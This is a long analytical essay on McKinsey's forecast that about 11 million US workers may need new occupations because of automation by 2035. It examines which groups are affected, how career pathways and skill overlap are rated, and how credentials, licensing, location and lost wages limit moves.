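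The follow-up also considers who could benefit from investment in AI. White workers are 30 to 50 percent more likely than Black and Latino workers to work in the areas where McKinsey expects capital to concentrate over the next two decades, such as semiconductors, robotics and biotechnology. New demand in the table is still nearly equal because most new jobs are in much larger fields, such as healthcare. Investment in AI could therefore widen gaps in wealth and high-end pay without greatly changing the number of jobs available to each group.

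All the racial comparisons are based on the jobs people hold today. The method appears to give each group the average outlook for its current occupations, so it would assign a Black mail sorter and a White mail sorter the same risk even if employers laid off one group first. The results would also change if young Black and Latino workers entered different occupations from their parents, as many probably will over ten years.

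### Women and young workers

McKinsey's clearest estimate by sex, from 2023, is that women would be 1.5 times as likely as men to need a new occupation by 2030. The 2026 report projects large losses in office and administrative support, where women hold most jobs, which also suggests a higher risk for women.

But the gap between women and men has probably narrowed. In 2023 McKinsey expected transportation jobs, which are mostly held by men, to grow, and it now lists them as declining. Construction, where men are an even larger majority, is still growing, while growth in healthcare mainly benefits women. These shifts partly cancel out, so the 2023 ratio is a poor guide to the split between women and men among the 11 million.

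The effect by age is harder to work out. EconoTimes describes much of what automation could remove as routine work in entry-level jobs, which suggests that young people will bear a large part of the loss. But the number of transitioning workers is a poor measure of harm to the young. If an insurer stops hiring trainee clerks and lets older clerks retire, no clerk has to find a new occupation. The young people who would have become clerks have missed out on a job, but they aren't transitioning workers because they never entered the occupation.

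The total of 11 million includes older workers in very different situations. Those close to retirement may be able to stay in their jobs until they leave the workforce, but those who lose a job at 55 have less time than younger workers to recover the cost of retraining.

### Why studies of AI exposure point to better-paid workers

Research on exposure to AI often seems to reach the opposite conclusion about pay. In *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers*, an article for the research organization Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Monroe (2025) reported higher exposure among better-paid workers, although the result depends on how people use AI. This is plausible because AI software can draft a contract or analyze a budget but cannot unload a truck.

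Exposure generally measures how much of a job AI could do or assist with. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now publishes its own categories, comparing occupations by theoretical and observed exposure. Neither kind of exposure shows whether employers will need fewer people. A highly exposed occupation can grow while a less exposed one shrinks.

| | Financial analyst | Warehouse packer |
|---|---|---|
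| Hours automated by 2035 | 65% | 45% |
| Displaced share of automated hours | 20% | 55% |
| Labor demand removed | 13% | 25% |
| New demand | 18% | 12% |
| Net change | +5% | −13% |

Automation affects more of the analyst's work than the packer's, but the packer is the one who may need a new occupation. Exposure studies and McKinsey's forecast can both be right, because the studies measure how much of a job automation could affect and the forecast estimates how many workers may need new occupations.

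McKinsey also counts technologies that many exposure studies leave out. A measure that considers only software would miss robots, which mostly affect physical and often low-paid work, and could miss older kinds of automation. For example, College Transitions gives cashiers an AI exposure score only just above the median and attributes their decline to self-checkout, mobile payment and automated retail.

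*Two Types of Vanishing Jobs*, a second analysis by College Transitions, divides the declining occupations in the official projections for 2024 to 2034 by their exposure to AI. The 103 occupations with high exposure have an average salary of $62,000, compared with $50,000 for the 125 with low exposure.

McKinsey attributes the decline of the first 103 occupations to AI, but the data are not enough to establish this, because an occupation exposed to AI may be shrinking for other reasons. The difference in pay is still informative, because a study limited to AI would focus on the better-paid part of the decline, whereas McKinsey's model covers all of it.

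Robots explain only part of why displacement is concentrated among low-paid workers. If robotics stopped advancing, packers and dishwashers would be much safer, but clerks and cashiers, many of whom are also low-paid, would still face software and self-checkout. Whether technology replaces workers or assists them therefore probably matters more than robotics.

That split reflects McKinsey's judgment about which work is standardized, easy to check and low-stakes, and such work tends to be poorly paid. If the displaced share were 38 percent in every occupation, much of the difference between low-paid and high-paid workers would disappear. The rest would depend on where automation spreads and where new demand appears.

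The judgment is reasonable for a hospital, where a doctor must answer for each decision. It is less convincing for a law firm or a software company, where one senior employee could check the output of AI systems that replace several juniors. Gioino cites Stanford research that finds lower employment among young workers in some jobs highly exposed to AI. If employers automate more of this work than McKinsey assumes, the 11 million would include more well-paid professionals, and the total could rise.

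## Why only one in seven has a direct path to a growing job

Of the 11 million workers in the base case, about 14 percent have a direct pathway into a growing job, 41 percent (about 4.5 million people) have a winding one, and 45 percent (about 5 million) have only an unpaved one. Neely (2026) reports this split in *The jobs number is the easy part (State of AI)*, taking it from a newsletter's summary of the McKinsey report. It agrees with the two shares that Ramírez and colleagues state directly, one in seven for direct pathways and "almost half" for unpaved ones.

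### How McKinsey rates a pathway

McKinsey rates moves between occupations, not individual workers, so every mail sorter gets the same rating for a move to dispatching, whatever their previous jobs. Each declining occupation also has many possible destinations. The 14 percent presumably includes anyone whose best available move is direct, even if all their other options are unpaved.

| Pathway | Description by Ramírez and colleagues | Training time according to Neely |
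|---|---|---|
| Direct | Growing occupation, limited retraining and no loss of income | Under six months |
| Winding | More new skills or a pay cut | Up to two years |
| Unpaved | Large skill gaps, lower wages or additional required credentials | No figure |

In their summary, Ramírez and colleagues describe the moves open to the one in seven as needing "no or very limited retraining". That is consistent with a six-month limit, but they don't state one, so the six-month and two-year limits come from the newsletter that Neely used. The newsletter's percentages match McKinsey's where both exist, which makes the time limits more believable, but the limits are best treated as approximate. Neely also lists strong skill overlap as a condition for a direct pathway but gives no numerical threshold.

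It is also unclear whether the months cover only the time needed to earn legally required credentials, which is McKinsey's fourth condition, or training in general, which is what Neely writes about. The two can differ a lot. A factory worker may need months to learn to run a machine for which the law requires no credential, and a home health aide can finish a short certification course and still have most of the job to learn.

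The share is low partly because a direct pathway has to meet all four conditions. If 60 percent of possible moves met each condition, and the conditions were independent of one another, only about 13 percent of moves would meet all four (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

But workers can choose among occupations. If each worker had ten such moves to choose from, about 75 percent would have at least one direct pathway. The actual share is far lower, probably because the same gap tends to rule out many of a worker's options at once. Someone without a college degree falls short for every growing job that requires one, and someone who has never used a computer at work would lack that experience for most office jobs.

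McKinsey is much more lenient about what counts as a pathway at all. Ramírez and colleagues write that every transitioning worker has a route into growing work, but they count an unpaved pathway as a route, however large the skill gap. They add that barriers can block any pathway in practice. Their claim that everyone has a route is therefore weak evidence of how many people could take one.

Barriers also make the 14 percent harder to interpret, because it is unclear whether the modelers lowered the ratings for barriers before or after counting. If they lowered them before, 14 percent is their estimate of the share of people who can move easily. If they lowered them after, that share is smaller, because the fourth condition leaves out credentials that many employers ask for but the law does not require.

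### Computing skill overlap

McKinsey takes its skill lists from Lightcast, a labor market data company that extracts the skills listed in job postings, and ESCO, the European Commission's classification of skills and occupations. It measures overlap as the share of the new occupation's required skills that a worker already has.

Consider a bank teller who wants to become a hospital admissions clerk. The list below is invented and much shorter than a real one.

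| Skill the admissions clerk needs | Does the teller have it? | Share of the clerk's time |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting and directing visitors | Yes | 10% |
| Taking payments | Yes | 5% |
| Entering records | Yes | 15% |
| Handling complaints | Yes | 5% |
| Keeping information confidential | Yes | 5% |
| Scheduling appointments | No | 20% |
| Using medical terms | No | 10% |
| Checking insurance coverage | No | 30% |

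The teller has five of the eight skills an admissions clerk needs, an overlap of 63 percent. If a teller's job requires ten skills, including these five, an admissions clerk who wants to become a teller has an overlap of only 50 percent.

The result also depends on how the modelers weight the skills. The teller's five skills take up only 40 percent of the clerk's working time, so weighting by time would lower the overlap from 63 to 40 percent. Ramírez and colleagues define overlap as a share of skills, but Catlin and Kutcher describe the 58 percent overlap between administrative assistants and project managers as tasks that make up 58 percent of what a project manager does. The two descriptions give the same number only if the model weights skills by time or the two measures happen to coincide.

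The measured overlap also depends on how finely the list divides skills. If the modelers split "checking insurance coverage" into confirming eligibility, requesting approval and estimating the patient's bill, the clerk would need ten skills and the teller's overlap would fall to 50 percent, although neither job had changed. The meaning of a threshold for strong overlap therefore depends on the skill list used.

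Some skills are more useful to a worker because many occupations require them. A teller who learned to schedule appointments would raise their skill overlap with admissions work from 63 to 75 percent and would also have more of the skills needed for dispatching or office management. McKinsey calls skills that widen a worker's options "essential". It calls skills that lead to better-paid jobs "enabling", and those that prepare people for continuous change, such as adaptability and curiosity, "empowering". *Mapping Career Causeways*, an earlier study by the British innovation foundation Nesta, also uses ESCO and likewise concludes that a core group of skills can give at-risk workers more jobs to move into.

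### Three moves in detail

Catlin and Kutcher work through three moves out of declining occupations.

| Move | Skill overlap | Credential | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative assistant to project manager | 58% | Bachelor's degree and professional certification in many postings | Substantial gain |
| Packager to production fabrication | 52% | None | Meaningful raise |
| Dishwasher to home health aide | 20% | A month of instruction to become certified; many employers prefer a nursing assistant credential | Little room for improvement |

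An administrative assistant already plans, schedules, coordinates operations, documents decisions and deals with stakeholders. To become a project manager, the assistant would have to learn project-scheduling methods, process improvement, forecasting, quality management and business development. Catlin and Kutcher consider this gap manageable and see the degree and certification as the real hurdle, since these can take several years and cost thousands of dollars.

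Employers ask for those qualifications in the postings that Catlin and Kutcher describe, but the law does not require them, so the years spent earning them would not count under McKinsey's fourth condition. The move could score well on all four conditions (growing demand, higher pay, most of the skills in place and no legally required credential) and still be out of reach for many assistants. McKinsey's rating of this pathway depends on whether the modelers adjust for such barriers.

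A packager faces no such requirement. Experience with lifting, quality control and equipment such as forklifts carries over to fabrication, but the packager would still have to learn mechanical assembly, drilling, fine motor skills and more advanced quality procedures. Some of this involves training on specific equipment, which may be hard to get before being hired. How good the pathway is therefore depends partly on whether manufacturers will hire people who can't yet do the whole job. Robots still lack fine motor control, which may be one reason McKinsey expects this work to grow.

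The dishwasher who becomes an aide has the largest skill gap. A new aide must learn to assist patients and assess vital signs, and a skill overlap of 20 percent would presumably make this pathway unpaved. But certification takes only a month of instruction, well within Neely's six-month limit for a direct pathway. Employers prefer a nursing assistant credential, which takes longer, but don't require it.

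Among the three moves, the one with the highest overlap could take the longest to complete, while the one with the lowest overlap legally requires only a month of training. Three examples cannot show how common such mismatches are, but they do show that overlap is an unreliable guide to training time. It is based on the number of skills a worker lacks, so helping a patient out of bed and forecasting a project's budget each count as one or a few missing skills, even if one takes much longer to learn.

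The examples also suggest different remedies. The dishwasher would benefit most from training, but the assistant might benefit more from an employer dropping its degree requirement than from any course.

### The gap between low-paid and high-paid workers

Gioino reports that about 10 percent of the lowest-paid transitioning workers have direct pathways, compared with almost 40 percent of the best-paid. This gap is surprising because McKinsey's condition on pay favors low-paid workers. A dishwasher who changes occupation is unlikely to earn less, whereas a well-paid manager easily could. If pay were the main obstacle, low-paid workers would be more likely than high-paid ones to have a direct pathway.

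The gap must therefore come mainly from skills and credentials. One reason is that most of the growing jobs are well paid, and McKinsey notes that they tend to require more skills. A displaced financial manager already has many of those skills and probably the degree, while a displaced cashier usually has neither.

Workers in the top bracket have much better odds, but there are few of them among the 11 million. Suppose the brackets are fifths of the workforce, with a 14 percent risk of having to change occupation in the lowest fifth and just under 2 percent in the highest, as estimated earlier. The direct pathways would then divide as follows:

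| Wage bracket | Transitioning workers | Share with a direct pathway | Number with a direct pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 4.4 million | 10% | 440,000 |
| Middle three-fifths | 6.0 million | about 15% | 870,000 |
| Highest fifth | 0.6 million | almost 40% | 230,000 |

The middle row is calculated from the other two rows and the overall share of 14 percent. On these assumptions, middle earners are only slightly better off than the lowest-paid, and people near the top have most of the advantage. The middle average could still hide large differences. For example, the share could be 25 percent in the second-highest fifth and near 10 percent in the other two middle fifths.

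Nesta found a similar pattern with its own method, which separates viable job moves from those that are also desirable. Workers at high risk of automation had fewer desirable moves than other workers, and those with less training and work experience were less mobile. Some desirable moves also led to jobs that automation could threaten later. These results support McKinsey's finding that the workers most likely to need a new occupation have the fewest good options, but both studies compare lists of skills, so they could share the same errors.

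### How many workers would lose income

Press accounts disagree about what happens to the pay of workers who lack a direct path. 金融界's *麦肯锡：AI或迫使1100万美国劳动者转向新职业* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese financial news site, reports that about six in seven of the affected workers may need extensive training and risk lower income. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reported the same day that six in seven need a great deal of retraining and will lose income. Other coverage puts moves into lower-paid work at only about 3 percent of transitions, or some 305,000 people.

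A direct pathway, as McKinsey defines it, requires both limited retraining and no loss of pay. The six in seven workers without one would have to retrain substantially, take a pay cut or earn an additional credential. The IT之家 item replaces that "or" with "and", but it does not follow from McKinsey's definitions that all six in seven will lose income. An administrative assistant who studied for two years and then earned far more as a project manager would be among them.

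It is also unlikely that six in seven transitioning workers, about 9.4 million people, would take a pay cut, because most of them are probably low-paid already. The bottom two wage quintiles hold 70 percent of declining employment. If transitioning workers are distributed the same way, about 7.7 million are low-paid and 3.3 million are not. Even if all 3.3 million took a pay cut, another 6.1 million low-paid workers, almost four in five, would have to take one too. These workers already earn close to the least that full-time work pays, and McKinsey expects growing jobs to pay more on average than declining ones.

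The descriptions of the winding and unpaved groups also suggest that training is the main obstacle. Neely says the 41 percent face up to two years of retraining and does not mention lower pay. Gioino attributes unpaved pathways to large skill gaps or credential requirements.

The 3 percent figure is consistent with all of this, and 305,000 is about 2.8 percent of 11 million. If the figure is right, of every 100 workers who need new occupations, 14 have a direct pathway, about 83 lack one but could keep or raise their pay, and about 3 would have to accept lower pay.

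The share of workers who end up poorer will probably be higher than 3 percent. A model that rates moves between occupations has to compare typical pay in the two, but newcomers rarely earn the typical wage. Suppose packers average $38,000 and fabricators $44,000. The model would record a $6,000 raise, but a packer with 20 years' experience who earns $46,000 and starts in fabrication at $37,000 would lose $9,000 a year at first. The comparison also leaves out wages lost during training and workers who take whatever job is available instead of completing the pathway. Measuring the effect of these omissions would require records of what people earned after changing occupation.

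The two figures therefore measure different things. Six in seven is the share of transitioning workers for whom the move would be difficult, and 3 percent is probably the share whose best available occupation typically pays less than their current one.

### What skill lists leave out

A skill list describes an occupation, but people in the same occupation differ in their skills. *UK Skills Mismatch in 2030 (Technical Appendix)*, written for the Industrial Strategy Council, which advised the British government, notes that workers may not be fully proficient in every skill their job requires. Others may be more capable than their job lets them show, or have skills they can't use in it.

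These differences can make McKinsey's ratings wrong in either direction. A dishwasher who spent five years caring for a parent may already know much of a home health aide's work, but gets the same 20 percent rating as every other dishwasher. An administrative assistant whose department never let assistants coordinate anything may fall well short of 58 percent. Underestimates may be more common among low-paid workers, because simple jobs use fewer of a person's abilities. If so, the share of low-paid workers with a realistic direct pathway is somewhat higher than 10 percent.

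One alternative is to look at the moves people have made. Markle's *Unlocking Job Progressions Executive Summary* (2022) describes an analysis of the job histories of 29 million people across more than 800 occupations, which also considered job growth and susceptibility to automation. If thousands of dishwashers have become home health aides, the move is possible, even if the two jobs' skill lists don't match. But job histories are also biased, because they contain few examples of moves that employers have long refused to consider. An assistant without a degree might make a good project manager, for example, but employers rarely hire such people for the job. Skill lists can identify these moves, so the two methods complement each other.

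A job title reflects some things that a count of skills misses. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026), a study of how AI agents could affect jobs in several US regions, argues against retraining displaced workers as software engineers. It recommends jobs that use their existing knowledge. For example, a former paralegal could check contracts for clauses that an AI system has invented. Learning contract law takes years, much longer than learning to use the AI tool, but a simple count of skills would weight them equally.

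Skill lists also go out of date, so a pathway rated on today's requirements may look quite different by the time someone takes it. In its November 2025 report, McKinsey introduced a Skill Change Index, which measures how much automation could affect each skill over time, and concluded that nearly every occupation's skills will shift by 2030. Accounting and coding could change the most, and negotiation and coaching the least. Ramírez and colleagues report that demand for a newer skill, AI fluency (the ability to use and manage AI tools), has increased elevenfold since 2022.

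AI can raise or lower the overlap in skills between the two jobs. Suppose AI takes over half of the project management work that assistants already know how to do, such as scheduling and keeping records, and none of the rest. The skills assistants have would fall from 58 points to 29, while the skills they lack would stay at 42, so the overlap would drop to 41 percent (29 out of 71). If AI instead takes over half of the work assistants don't know how to do, such as forecasting, the overlap would rise to 73 percent (58 out of 79). That would make the move easier, unless AI also reduced the number of project managers employers need.

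That last possibility is a serious one for this pathway. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* places project management specialists in the San Francisco Bay Area above its threshold for moderate risk from AI agents by 2026, along with 83 of the other 235 occupations it examines. An exposed occupation can still grow, so this is consistent with McKinsey's forecast, but an assistant who spends years on a degree is relying on demand for project managers to hold up beyond graduation.

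### Whether there are enough openings

McKinsey's definition of a pathway includes demand for workers in the new occupation, but a growing occupation may not have room for everyone with the right skills. Suppose 40,000 people must leave each of three declining occupations, and all of them have a direct pathway to dispatching, which will add 50,000 jobs. All 120,000 would count as having a direct pathway, but at least 70,000 could not get one of the new dispatching jobs. Some of them might still find work through direct pathways to other occupations or by replacing dispatchers who retire.

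To avoid this problem, the modelers would have to assign each opening to only one worker. The published definition calls a pathway a "potential transition" and does not mention this step. If the modelers skipped it, the 14 percent is an upper limit on the share of transitioning workers who could make direct moves at the same time.

Growing occupations need about 16 million more workers, according to the earlier reconstruction of McKinsey's totals. That is ten times the number of people with a direct pathway, so the total number of openings is not the constraint. Some occupations would still be crowded, most likely those that pay better without requiring much training, because displaced workers from many fields would apply for them, along with school leavers and people already employed elsewhere.

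McKinsey predicted intense competition for good, viable occupations in an earlier article about moves into better jobs, *Unlocking experience-based job progressions for millions of workers*. These occupations included "gateway" jobs, which help people build the skills for better-paid work. McKinsey estimated that such occupations would provide nearly 20 percent of employment growth over the following year. That forecast was for an economic recovery, so the percentage doesn't apply to 2035, but the same problem arises whenever many people want the same few good jobs.

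Retirement, by contrast, adds openings. When an older dispatcher retires, the employer needs a replacement even if dispatching is not growing. These vacancies could provide work for many people whom a count of new jobs would leave out. They also make some moves into stable occupations worthwhile, although McKinsey's definition of a direct pathway includes only moves into growing ones.

### Independent measures of the capacity to adapt

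*AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of research on how much of each occupation AI could do, reports that Manning and colleagues (2026) paired estimates of exposure with an index of workers' capacity to respond to displacement. They found that exposure and adaptability were positively correlated. People in highly exposed occupations tend to be financially secure, skilled and well connected, so they are relatively well placed to find other work. But some workers, concentrated in particular occupational groups and regions, have high exposure and little capacity to adapt.

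This is fairly consistent with McKinsey's report, though it sounds more optimistic. Manning and colleagues consider everyone whose work AI could affect, including many professionals who may never need to leave their occupation. McKinsey's one in seven is a share of only those who do have to leave, most of whom are low-paid. Both find that better-off workers are in a stronger position. McKinsey's gap between 10 and almost 40 percent is what one would expect if skills and adaptability tend to rise with pay.

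The index also covers factors that McKinsey's four conditions omit, including savings and personal contacts. A clerk with a year's savings and a cousin who manages a clinic has a much better chance of moving into health care than a colleague with neither, but McKinsey rates their pathways the same. Including these factors would probably widen the gap between low-paid and higher-paid workers, since low-paid workers tend to have less saved. It could also help identify which of the 4.5 million people with winding pathways are likely to complete the training and which would need financial help.

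Neither approach measures whether workers want the jobs on offer. *AI Exposure Scores* criticizes exposure research for this omission and describes one attempt to correct it, an audit of 844 tasks in 104 occupations. The researchers asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over and how much human involvement they preferred, then compared the answers with what AI could do. A similar survey would be useful for pathways. Some dishwashers would welcome work as a home health aide, but others would refuse to bathe and lift patients at any wage they are likely to receive, so far fewer people may take a pathway than have one.

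## Credentials, location and lost pay as barriers

Some workers have the skills for a growing job and want it but lack the credential. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that a credential is required or preferred for roughly 85 percent of growing jobs. The law requires one in 38 percent of growing employment, and employers prefer one in another 47 percent. These two figures add up to 85, so both must be shares of all growing employment, although Estrada describes the 38 percent as a share "of those jobs", meaning the 85 percent.

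### Legal requirements and employers' preferences

| Credential | Share of growing employment | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by law | 38% | Certification for a home health aide | Legislatures and regulators |
| Preferred by employers | 47% | Bachelor's degree for a project manager | Employers |
| None | 15% | Production fabrication | Not applicable |

Catlin and Kutcher conclude that "nearly half the credential problem" is a hiring convention, which is easier to change than a safety rule. But the share is 55 percent by their own figures (47 of 85).

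Employers' preferences also matter in some jobs that the table lists under legal requirements. In McKinsey's glossary, a credential can be legally required, preferred by employers, or both. The two shares add up to 85, so the modelers must have put each job in only one category, presumably the legal one if both applied. If a state abolished the certificate for home health aides, for example, many employers could still ask for the nursing assistant credential they prefer.

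Employers are not always free to drop a preference for credentials. A consulting firm may ask for certified project managers because its clients do, and a hospital may ask for credentials beyond the legal minimum because its insurer expects them.

The 85 percent figure doesn't show how long the credentials take to earn, since it counts an aide's month of instruction and a surgeon's decade of training equally. Many credentials require only short training, and more than a third of workers hold a nondegree credential, according to *The Role of Nondegree Credentials in Education and Training* (Strohl, 2026). But the credential a worker already has may not qualify them for a new occupation. A forklift certificate, for example, doesn't help a warehouse worker who applies to a clinic.

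If these shares apply to the 16 million jobs that growing occupations would add under the earlier reconstruction of McKinsey's totals, about 6.1 million of those jobs legally require a credential, employers prefer one for 7.5 million, and 2.4 million have neither a requirement nor a preference. Those 2.4 million jobs could employ fewer than a quarter of the 11 million workers who may need new occupations. If every employer dropped its preference, 9.9 million jobs would require no credential, still slightly fewer than the number of workers. However, some of these workers already have the degree or license they need, and retirements will create more openings.

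### Whether "one in seven" allows for employers' preferences

McKinsey counts only legally required credentials when it rates a move between occupations. It could therefore rate an administrative assistant's move into project management as direct even if most employers would reject the assistant for lack of a degree.

Ramírez and colleagues don't state whether they adjusted the one-in-seven figure for such barriers, but they probably didn't. The four conditions in their formal definition of a pathway's quality don't include barriers such as employers' preferences. They also write that barriers can "twist or block otherwise viable pathways", which suggests that they rated the pathways first and considered barriers afterward. However, their glossary describes barriers as "degrading the quality of a pathway", so they might have reclassified some pathways from direct to winding before counting.

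On that reading, the share of workers who could make a direct move under present hiring practices is below 14 percent. A rough calculation shows how far below it could be. No credential is legally required for 62 percent of growing employment, but employers prefer one for about three-quarters of those jobs, or 47 percent of all growing employment. The calculation assumes that all direct pathways lead to jobs with no legally required credential, that employers prefer credentials as often for those jobs as for the rest of the 62 percent, and that they enforce this preference strictly.

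| Workers who already hold the preferred credential | Share of the 11 million able to make a direct move |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One-third | 7% |
| Two-thirds | 11% |
| All | 14% |

The lowest figure is too pessimistic, because many of the better-paid workers with direct pathways have degrees and some workers have more than one direct pathway. Employers also hire people who lack a qualification they prefer but don't require, especially when applicants are scarce. A share of 7 to 11 percent is plausible.

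If McKinsey adjusted for barriers before counting, employers could raise the 14 percent by dropping their preferences. If it didn't, dropping them would let more of those workers make the move without changing the published figure.

The condition on legal credentials is also incomplete, because it covers only the time needed to get them. Applicants may also have to pay fees or pass an exam, and some licenses may exclude people with certain criminal convictions. Requirements often differ between states, so a single national rating will be too lenient for some workers and too strict for others.

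### Licensing, mobility and safety

Catlin and Kutcher propose that states cut back their licensing requirements. They also write that legally required credentials are concentrated in work where safety and public trust are at stake. This concentration limits how much states could safely cut.

Licensing seems to reduce movement between occupations. In *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity*, Morris Kleiner and Ming Xu (2020) compared US workers with and without a government-issued license and found that licensed workers were 24 percent less likely to switch occupations in the following year. Licensing rules may not cause all of that difference, because someone who spent three years qualifying as a nurse probably intended to stay, and licensed work often pays well enough to make leaving unattractive.

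Licensing affects the 11 million more by keeping them out of new occupations than by discouraging them from leaving old ones, since most clerks, cashiers and packers have no license to give up. Kleiner and Xu found that licensing also reduced entry into occupations, and did so more for people with jobs than for those without. They attribute the difference to the pay that people with jobs would have to give up to earn a license. A cashier who waits until the shop closes may therefore lose less pay by training than one who tries to leave early, although the early leaver has more time to prepare.

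Licensing can also discourage people from moving to another state. Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner (2020), in *Is Occupational Licensing a Barrier to Interstate Migration?*, studied 22 licensed occupations. They found that people in occupations with state-specific exams moved between states 36 percent less than people in other occupations, but found no such reduction for occupations with a national exam. Lawyers also moved more after states agreed to recognize one another's licenses. These results suggest that states could remove much of this barrier without abolishing any license, by using the same exam or recognizing each other's licenses.

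Recognizing other states' licenses doesn't always help. The Nurse Licensure Compact lets a nurse licensed in one member state work in the others. In *Labor Supply Effects of Occupational Regulation* (2016), Christina DePasquale and Kevin Stange found no increase in nurses' mobility or in the supply of nurses after states joined, even in counties bordering another member state. Nursing already had a national examination, so the compact may have removed only some paperwork and fees. McKinsey expects much of the job growth to be in healthcare, so this result is discouraging for anyone hoping that agreements between states will fill vacancies there.

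The argument for licensing is that customers often can't judge quality. A patient can't easily tell whether a nurse is competent, and a mistake may be impossible to undo. Historical evidence on midwives supports this argument. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson et al., 2020) used the different dates at which US states and cities began to regulate midwives in the early 20th century, and found that requiring a license reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 percent.

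The benefits of licensing are harder to find outside medicine. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato et al., 2020) examined an online marketplace for home improvement. Customers gave much more attention to prices and reviews than to whether a contractor had a license. Stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure of safety, since a homeowner may be happy with wiring that causes a fire years later. Even so, the study gives states a reason to review licenses for low-risk trades.

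Cutting credential requirements is therefore best supported where mistakes do little harm and customers can see the result. Much of the legally required part of McKinsey's 38 percent is probably in healthcare, where the case for keeping the requirements is strongest, so cutting requirements would not by itself open many of the growing jobs.

Catlin and Kutcher's other proposal for states, making credentials "modular and stackable", fits healthcare better. Short qualifications would add up to longer ones. An aide could qualify as a nursing assistant, work for a year, and then count that training toward a nursing license. The standard for nurses would stay the same, but the worker could earn money between courses. This works only if each module qualifies the worker for a better job. If employers ignore the certificates until the worker has all of them, splitting up the course doesn't lead to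 a better job any sooner.

### What happens when employers drop degree requirements

For the 47 percent that depends on employers, Catlin and Kutcher recommend hiring on demonstrated skills, dropping degree requirements unless the law imposes them, using practical assessments, and creating apprenticeships for existing staff. McKinsey had already recommended in its 2023 report on generative AI that employers hire for skills and competencies rather than credentials.

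Many companies have announced that they no longer require degrees, but the effect on hiring has been small. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a study by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, compared hires before and after large companies removed the requirement from some 11,300 roles. The share of hires in those roles without a bachelor's degree rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points. Few roles had dropped the requirement, so the change benefited fewer than one in 700 workers hired nationwide in 2023.

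Companies varied widely around this average. About 37 percent of those studied changed their practice and increased their hiring of people without degrees into these roles by nearly 20 percent. Another 45 percent changed their job postings but hired much as before. The remaining 18 percent made progress at first but then returned to their old hiring practices.

A small effect is not surprising, because a posting affects only who may apply. A manager with an hour to choose ten of 200 applicants for interview can still use degrees to shorten the list quickly. A practical assessment gives the manager another way to judge applicants, so it is probably the more important half of McKinsey's advice.

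Suppose employers dropped a degree requirement for all 7.5 million openings in McKinsey's forecast where they prefer a credential, and the share of hires without degrees rose by the same 3.5 points. About 260,000 more of those jobs would then go to people without degrees, equal to less than 3 percent of the 9.4 million transitioning workers who have no direct pathway. If employers followed the more committed companies instead, the number would be several times higher. This calculation is only illustrative because the 47 percent also includes certificates and previous job titles.

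Some evidence suggests that employers benefit when they drop degree requirements. In the same study, workers without degrees who got jobs that used to require one were 10 percentage points more likely to stay than their colleagues with degrees. They may have stayed because they had fewer offers elsewhere, but either way the employer saves the cost of replacing them. The result may not hold if employers hire many more such workers, because managers presumably chose the most promising applicants first.

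Markle's *Taking a skills based approach to building the future workforce* describes a health care provider that couldn't find enough suitable nursing assistants. The provider removed the requirement for previous experience from its postings and set up a clinical training program with a local technical college, which trained 200 new nursing assistants. It still required clinical skills but gave people a way to acquire them, which a company that only edits its postings doesn't do. This is a single case selected by promoters of skills-based hiring, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often it does.

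McKinsey's argument is weaker on cost. Catlin and Kutcher claim that these practices cost less than hiring a credentialed outsider. That is plausible in their example, a company that lays off administrative staff in one division while advertising for project coordinators in another, because it would save on both severance and recruitment. It is less obvious for a small firm that trains a clerk for a year and then loses her to a competitor, which gets the benefit of the training. Such a firm may reasonably prefer applicants who paid for their own degrees.

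According to Estrada, McKinsey also recommends that companies track whether employees move into new roles, whether more positions go to internal candidates, and how the workers fare. Companies could then tell whether they are among the 45 percent that changed only their job postings.

### Jobs that workers must do in person

About 76 percent of growing jobs can't be done remotely, including work in hospitals, on construction sites and in data centers, according to McKinsey figures that Gioino reports. Workers could in principle do the other 24 percent or so, 3.8 million of the 16 million additional jobs, from anywhere.

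The 76 percent figure is a poor measure of how many people would have to move house, because most declining jobs, such as packing boxes or running a checkout, are also done in person. That number depends on whether the growing jobs are in the same places as the shrinking ones. Hospitals and home care agencies operate wherever people live, and an aging town needs more aides even if its shops are closing. A data center employs people in one county, and construction jobs last only as long as the project.

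Richard Florida told Gioino that manual work tends to spread almost evenly across the country, while cognitive work concentrates in big cities. If that remains true, location would limit the quality of available jobs more than their number. A rural mail carrier could probably find work as an aide nearby but might have to move for a well-paid management job.

Florida also thinks people are willing to move for opportunity, citing Canadians who left Toronto for Miami and newcomers to Nashville who like its lower taxes. People who choose a city for its tax rate are probably not typical of the 11 million. Low-paid workers give much more weight to distance. For *Navigating Opportunity*, Fuller, McKittrick and colleagues (2025) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people earning less than $40,000 a year. When asked what mattered most in choosing their job, 42 percent mentioned location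 or commute, compared with 37 percent who mentioned pay.

That answer makes sense for someone who shares a car or depends on a grandmother for childcare. A job 40 miles away that pays $3,000 more could leave that worker worse off. McKinsey's conditions for a pathway include demand and pay but not distance, so unless the modelers matched workers and openings by region, some direct pathways lead to jobs workers can't reach.

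### Months without pay

Catlin and Kutcher argue that even short training programs can be unaffordable because workers give up wages to attend. In their view, a parent or a person with little savings may be right to turn down a move that would bring a good return over ten years.

Suppose a clerk earns $36,000 a year and could earn $42,000 in a new occupation, but would have to stop working to train. The table excludes tuition, taxes and inflation.

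| Length of training | Wages given up | Extra pay over the rest of ten years | Net result after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $3,000 | $59,500 | +$56,500 |
| 6 months | $18,000 | $57,000 | +$39,000 |
| 2 years | $72,000 | $48,000 | −$24,000 |

Six months of training would leave this clerk $39,000 better off after ten years. But the clerk must first give up $18,000 of income, and a bank is unlikely to lend that much against a job the clerk doesn't have yet. Two years of training isn't worth it over ten years unless the new job pays at least $9,000 a year more. A clerk of 58 would have less than ten years to recover the cost.

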